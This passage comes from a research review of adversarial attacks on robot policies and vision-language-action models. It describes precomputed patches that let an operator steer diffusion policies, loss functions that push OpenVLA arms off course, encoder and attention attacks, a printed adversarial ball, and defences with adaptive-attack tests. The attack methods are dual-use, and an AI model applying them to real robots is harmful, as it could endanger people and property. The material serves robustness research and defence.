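In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to control diffusion policies rather than just disrupt them. They computed four patches in advance, one each to push the policy's actions forward, backward, left and right. A person then watches the robot and switches between patches. Because they optimised the patches beforehand, they had time to backpropagate through the denoising chain, which they shortened to a few steps.

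Each patch covered a quarter of the image and changed pixel values by up to 64/255. On the two navigation tasks, the patches moved the actions in the intended direction for only 66% to 97% of observations, depending on the sampling method. Even so, four researchers guided the robots to targets they chose in all 40 trials on each of four tasks, one of which used a real wheeled robot. When they held one patch in place without correcting, the simulated PushT robot drifted off course, so errors compound for the attacker too unless the operator corrects them.

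In the experiments, the attacker had the policy's weights and direct access to the camera's data. It is an open question whether printed patches could provide the same control.

### Defences for camera-driven policies

Neither Kalra's nor Chen's experiments included a defence. Kalra and colleagues suggest adversarial training, random changes to the input and regularising the image encoder. Chen and colleagues found that successful perturbations change the encoder's features far more than random noise does, so the encoder is also a natural place to start building a defence. FARE trains CLIP encoders to keep their features steady under perturbations of at most 4/255, a quarter of the budget Kalra's attack used.

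Zhang's regulariser could be added to behaviour cloning with little change, since it requires neither a reward nor a known correct action. Policy smoothing can certify task success in the same way it certifies reward, but Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes to estimate each guarantee, which would take a physical arm about 83 hours at 30 seconds per episode.

Tests of any such defence should include perturbations computed separately for each frame. On Lift, an undefended policy still succeeded 94% of the time under the precomputed targeted perturbation, so a defence tested only against that attack would have had few failures to prevent.

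## Attacks on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the blue cube", and outputs the robot's next action. An image encoder turns the images into features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and a final stage produces the action. Developers often start from a public VLA and train it further for their own robot, so an attacker may have access to the model the target was trained from.

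Most attacks alter the camera image, but some change the instruction instead. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose misleading words, and the VLA then failed in 79% of simulated runs.

### Bins and continuous actions

OpenVLA, a public model from 2024, represents each arm movement as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins, and the language model picks one bin for each. This makes control a set of classification problems, with logits and a cross-entropy loss, so attacks on image classifiers work on it with almost no changes.

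Action bins have an order, unlike classes such as "cat" and "toaster". If an action value runs from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide, so an attack that shifts the model's choice to the next bin causes a wrong label but hardly changes the robot's movement.

Pi0, from Physical Intelligence, outputs a short sequence of continuous actions. It generates them by flow matching, which refines random noise step by step, much as Diffusion Policy does. Because the actions aren't divided into bins, an attacker can't use a loss written for binned actions. The attacker can still compute gradients through the refinement steps, target the image encoder, or work only from the model's output movements.

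### Pushing the arm off course

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed a white-box attack around the order of the bins. For each number, it averages the bin values, weighted by the probabilities that OpenVLA gives them, and pulls this average towards the far end of the range:

minimise Σ (average bin value − farthest bin value)²

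Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the correct value is 0.7, and OpenVLA gives 0.7 a probability of 80% and 0.5 a probability of 20%. The average is 0.66, and the attack pushes it towards 0. Apart from this loss, the method is the same as for the 2017 adversarial patch.

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of the tasks without the adversarial patch and none with it. The patch was made using the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for Long, but it also defeated the models fine-tuned for the other three suites.

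Ordinary cross-entropy did almost as well, reducing task success to below 1%. The new loss had a larger advantage when the patch was made using the base model and real-world footage. In that setting, success on the Object suite was about 40% with cross-entropy patches and at most 1.2% with patches made using the new loss.

Wang and colleagues also tried to force chosen numbers to zero. Task success fell below 1% when they targeted any one of the position numbers, but only to 32% when they targeted one of the rotations, probably because many tasks don't need that rotation. Most of these results count failed tasks, which is weaker evidence of control than showing that the arm went where the attacker wanted. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) aims for this control with natural-looking patches meant to produce a chosen action.

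On a real arm, printed patches had an attack success rate of just over 43% in 100 trials. The paper gives no failure rate for the same arm without a patch. In the simulator, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without an attack, so some of the 43% may be ordinary failures.

### Disturbing the image encoder

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the encoders' weights. It uses a patch that moves the image's features away from those of the clean image and changes how closely they match the words of the instruction. Multimodal chatbots inherit the same weakness from shared encoders. The attack is untargeted, so any large change in the features is enough.

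The table gives average task success over the four LIBERO suites. All patches cover about 5% of the image.

| Model | No patch | Random noise patch | Encoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| Pi0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

The paper reports increases in failure of 74.7%, 62.0% and 31.4%, which are percentage points.

Pi0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, both use a second camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch into each view, which is harder to do with printed patches because the wrist camera moves. Attacking both views is much more effective than attacking one. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on OpenVLA-OFT in the Long suite. The model's success rate fell from its normal 93.2% to 68.4% with only the main camera attacked,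 48.2% with only the wrist camera attacked, and 10.0% with both attacked.

An attacker who has only the public base model does worse. With patches computed on that model, the fine-tuned OpenVLA had a success rate of 25% and Pi0 had 76%. Pi0's rate was only about 4 percentage points lower than with random noise.

### Patches that pass for the robot's arm

The patches from both groups came to look like the joints of a robot arm, although neither loss included a term for this resemblance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders overfit to robot arms because an arm takes up a large part of nearly every training image.

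Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed the patch in *VLA-Hijack* to resemble a robot arm to the model. They argue that a VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Their loss weakens the features of the real arm and makes the patch's features more like those of an arm and of words such as "robot" and "claw". The loss doesn't involve actions, so it can also be used on models that encode actions differently. They tested this transfer attack only in simulation.

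The patch in the table was made using the OpenVLA model for the Spatial suite. Each row shows task success averaged over four models, one per suite, and the OpenVLA row includes the model used to make the patch.

| Models | No patch | Random noise patch | Picture of an arm | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.5% | 68.2% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| UniVLA | 95.0% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 26.5% |
| CronusVLA | 91.8% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 79.0% |

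When transferred to UniVLA, the attack cut success to 0% on Object but only to 74.8% on Goal. CronusVLA's success rate fell by only 13 points. It uses several camera frames at once, which might make it more resistant, but the experiments don't isolate the reason.

Fu and colleagues report that their attack is much stronger than earlier ones, but the gap may partly reflect weak reruns of those earlier attacks. When they reran the patch attack from Wang's group, computing the patch on the base model from real-world footage, the OpenVLA models still succeeded 51% to 72% of the time. Wang's group had reported a 0% success rate for the models in the same setting.

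Better evidence comes from a different group, Wang, Xu and Li (2026). In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, they computed patches on the Spatial suite and tested them on all four suites. VLA-Hijack lowered Pi0's average success from 92% to 21%, while the encoder attack lowered it only to about 82%. The encoder attack did much less damage in this study than in the one by Xu's group. The number of camera views attacked may explain part of the difference.

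### A textured ball on the table

A patch pasted into the image stays in the same part of the image however the camera moves. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead optimised the texture of a ball of 3 cm radius in the robot's workspace. Like the texture of the 3D-printed turtle of 2017, it has to work from many angles and in different light.

The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, because the method estimates gradients from trial runs, much as query attacks on classifiers do from queries. Its loss is designed to make the robot fail its task, deviate from its normal path and change direction abruptly. Yang and colleagues describe the models' gradients as inaccessible, but Pi0's weights are public, so an attacker could compute its gradients directly and might do more damage.

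The experiments tested Pi0 and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA, on 13 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The hard setting adds random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects.

| Model and setting | No ball | With ball | Fall in points | Fall relative to "no ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| Pi0, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
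| Pi0, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The reductions of "31.2%-39.9%" in the paper's abstract are therefore percentage points, and the relative falls are much larger. (These success rates are averages of the 13 task results, and they differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.)

Yang and colleagues then printed the ball and tested it on a real two-armed robot in five tasks. Average success fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for Pi0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. This is stronger physical evidence than the 43% from Wang's group, because it includes success rates without the attack.

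### Noise, extra arms and clutter

A fall in task success shows the effect of an attack only if an ordinary distraction of the same size does less harm. Random noise patches generally do less harm than optimised ones. They lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 5 points in the experiments of Wang's group, 6 in Fu's and 21 in Xu's, while the optimised patches reduced it to almost zero.

A picture of a robot arm is a stronger baseline for judging optimised attacks. Wang, Xu and Li added a second, natural-looking arm to the image without optimising it. OpenVLA's average success fell from 68% to 4%, and Pi0's from 92% to 45%. On Pi0, this edit reduced success more than the encoder attack did in the same tests. Fu's picture of an arm, which covered only 5% of the image, was much less harmful. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from training data in which the only visible arm is the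 robot's own, and an attacker can exploit this weakness without gradients.

The ball experiments lack an obvious control, a plain ball of the same size. The control matters because distractions can lower success even without an attack. In the hard setting, clutter and lighting changes alone reduced Pi0's success to 35.7%, about as low as the adversarial ball reduced it on a tidy table.

One test by Yang and colleagues is a partial substitute. They optimised the texture only for abrupt changes of direction, and that ball caused a drop of 8 to 12 points. A plain ball would probably cause no larger a drop, so the optimised texture probably accounts for most of the overall fall.

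### Fine-tuning the encoder

Xu and colleagues also proposed a defence, which trains the image encoder on patched images:

minimise α‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + (1 − α)‖E(x with patch) − E₀(x)‖² over E

As in FARE, E₀ is the original encoder and E is the new one. The first term keeps the features of clean images close to those from E₀. The second is FARE's loss with patches instead of faint changes over the whole image. During training, the attack keeps updating its patch and regularly restarts from noise, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern.

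The table gives OpenVLA's average task success before and after fine-tuning:

| Patch | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Encoder attack | 0% | 34.2% |
| Action attack of Wang's group | 2.6% | 21.7% |

After training, random noise had almost no effect. Training can't reveal an object hidden behind a patch, so most of the 21-point drop that noise had caused must have come from the encoder's response to an unfamiliar pattern rather than from blocked views.

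The protection against optimised patches is partial and varies with the task. Success under the encoder attack was 60.6% on Spatial but 8.8% on Long. The action attack, which the training did not include, did more damage than the encoder attack, so 34.2% is not the worst case.

By the standards for classifiers, the main gap is the adaptive attack. The paper doesn't state whether the test patches were recomputed for the fine-tuned encoder. Zhang and colleagues filled this gap for OpenVLA-OFT by running the encoder attack again on the defended model:

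| Suite | Undefended, attacked | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On Goal, the defence kept most of its protection against the new patches. On Long, its measured gain fell from 75 points with the old patches to 34 with the new ones. Even the lower figures are upper bounds on the protection, because the new patches still used the loss that the defence was trained to resist.

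Zhang and colleagues did far more damage with a different loss, which targets the model's attention, the weights that determine which parts of the image influence the output. On the Goal suite, the ordinary OpenVLA with a fine-tuned encoder succeeded 60.4% of the time under the encoder attack but only 2.8% under the attention attack. Another fine-tuning method, SARF, kept success at 73.0%. The attention attack and SARF both come from earlier work by members of the same group, so tests by other researchers would be more convincing.

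Encoder fine-tuning also helped on a real arm controlled by Pi0. Over four tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition, average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with printed patches. Fine-tuning raised success with patches to 48.5%. The experiment used patches computed for the undefended model and did not include a printed noise patch for comparison.

The group's own method reuses the changes that fine-tuning makes to an encoder's weights. Adding the changes learned on two other tasks to a new task's encoder gave 45.8% on the real arm, almost as much as fine-tuning for the task itself.

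### Defences that leave the weights alone

Other defences look for the patch while the robot is working. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches the image for regions that attract unusual attention and are not part of the robot, then edits them. Against the action attack from Wang's group, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9%. Each decision took 0.55 seconds on average, which is slow for a moving arm. The patches came from existing attacks on undefended models, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a patch designed to evade the search.

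*CertVLA* (2026) aims to guarantee robustness. Like PatchCleanser, it masks parts of the image in turn and checks whether the resulting actions agree. According to Wang, Xu and Li, it takes a lot of computation because it runs the model many times.

Their own defence uses the robot's joint sensors, which image classifiers don't have. These sensors measure where the arm really is, and a patch can't change their readings. The defence calculates where the arm should appear in the image and compares that with where the encoder's features indicate an arm. If the two disagree, it masks the image regions responsible. Under VLA-Hijack, the defence raised average task success from 2% to 62% for OpenVLA and from 21% to 89% for Pi0, with almost no loss on clean images. In a test of one task on a real arm, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both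 the patch and the defence.

Wang, Xu and Li also tested an adaptive attack, which adds the detector's score to the loss of the action attack. The patch still worked when the score had a small weight, but the detector caught it, and a weight large enough to escape detection left the patch doing little more harm than random noise. An adaptive attack is the right kind of test, but this one covers one attack loss, one model and one task suite, and classifier detectors have often failed against attacks that their designers had not tried. A known limitation of the check is that it would miss a patch that changes how the encoder represents the object to be picked up but not the arm's features, because there would be no disagreement to detect.
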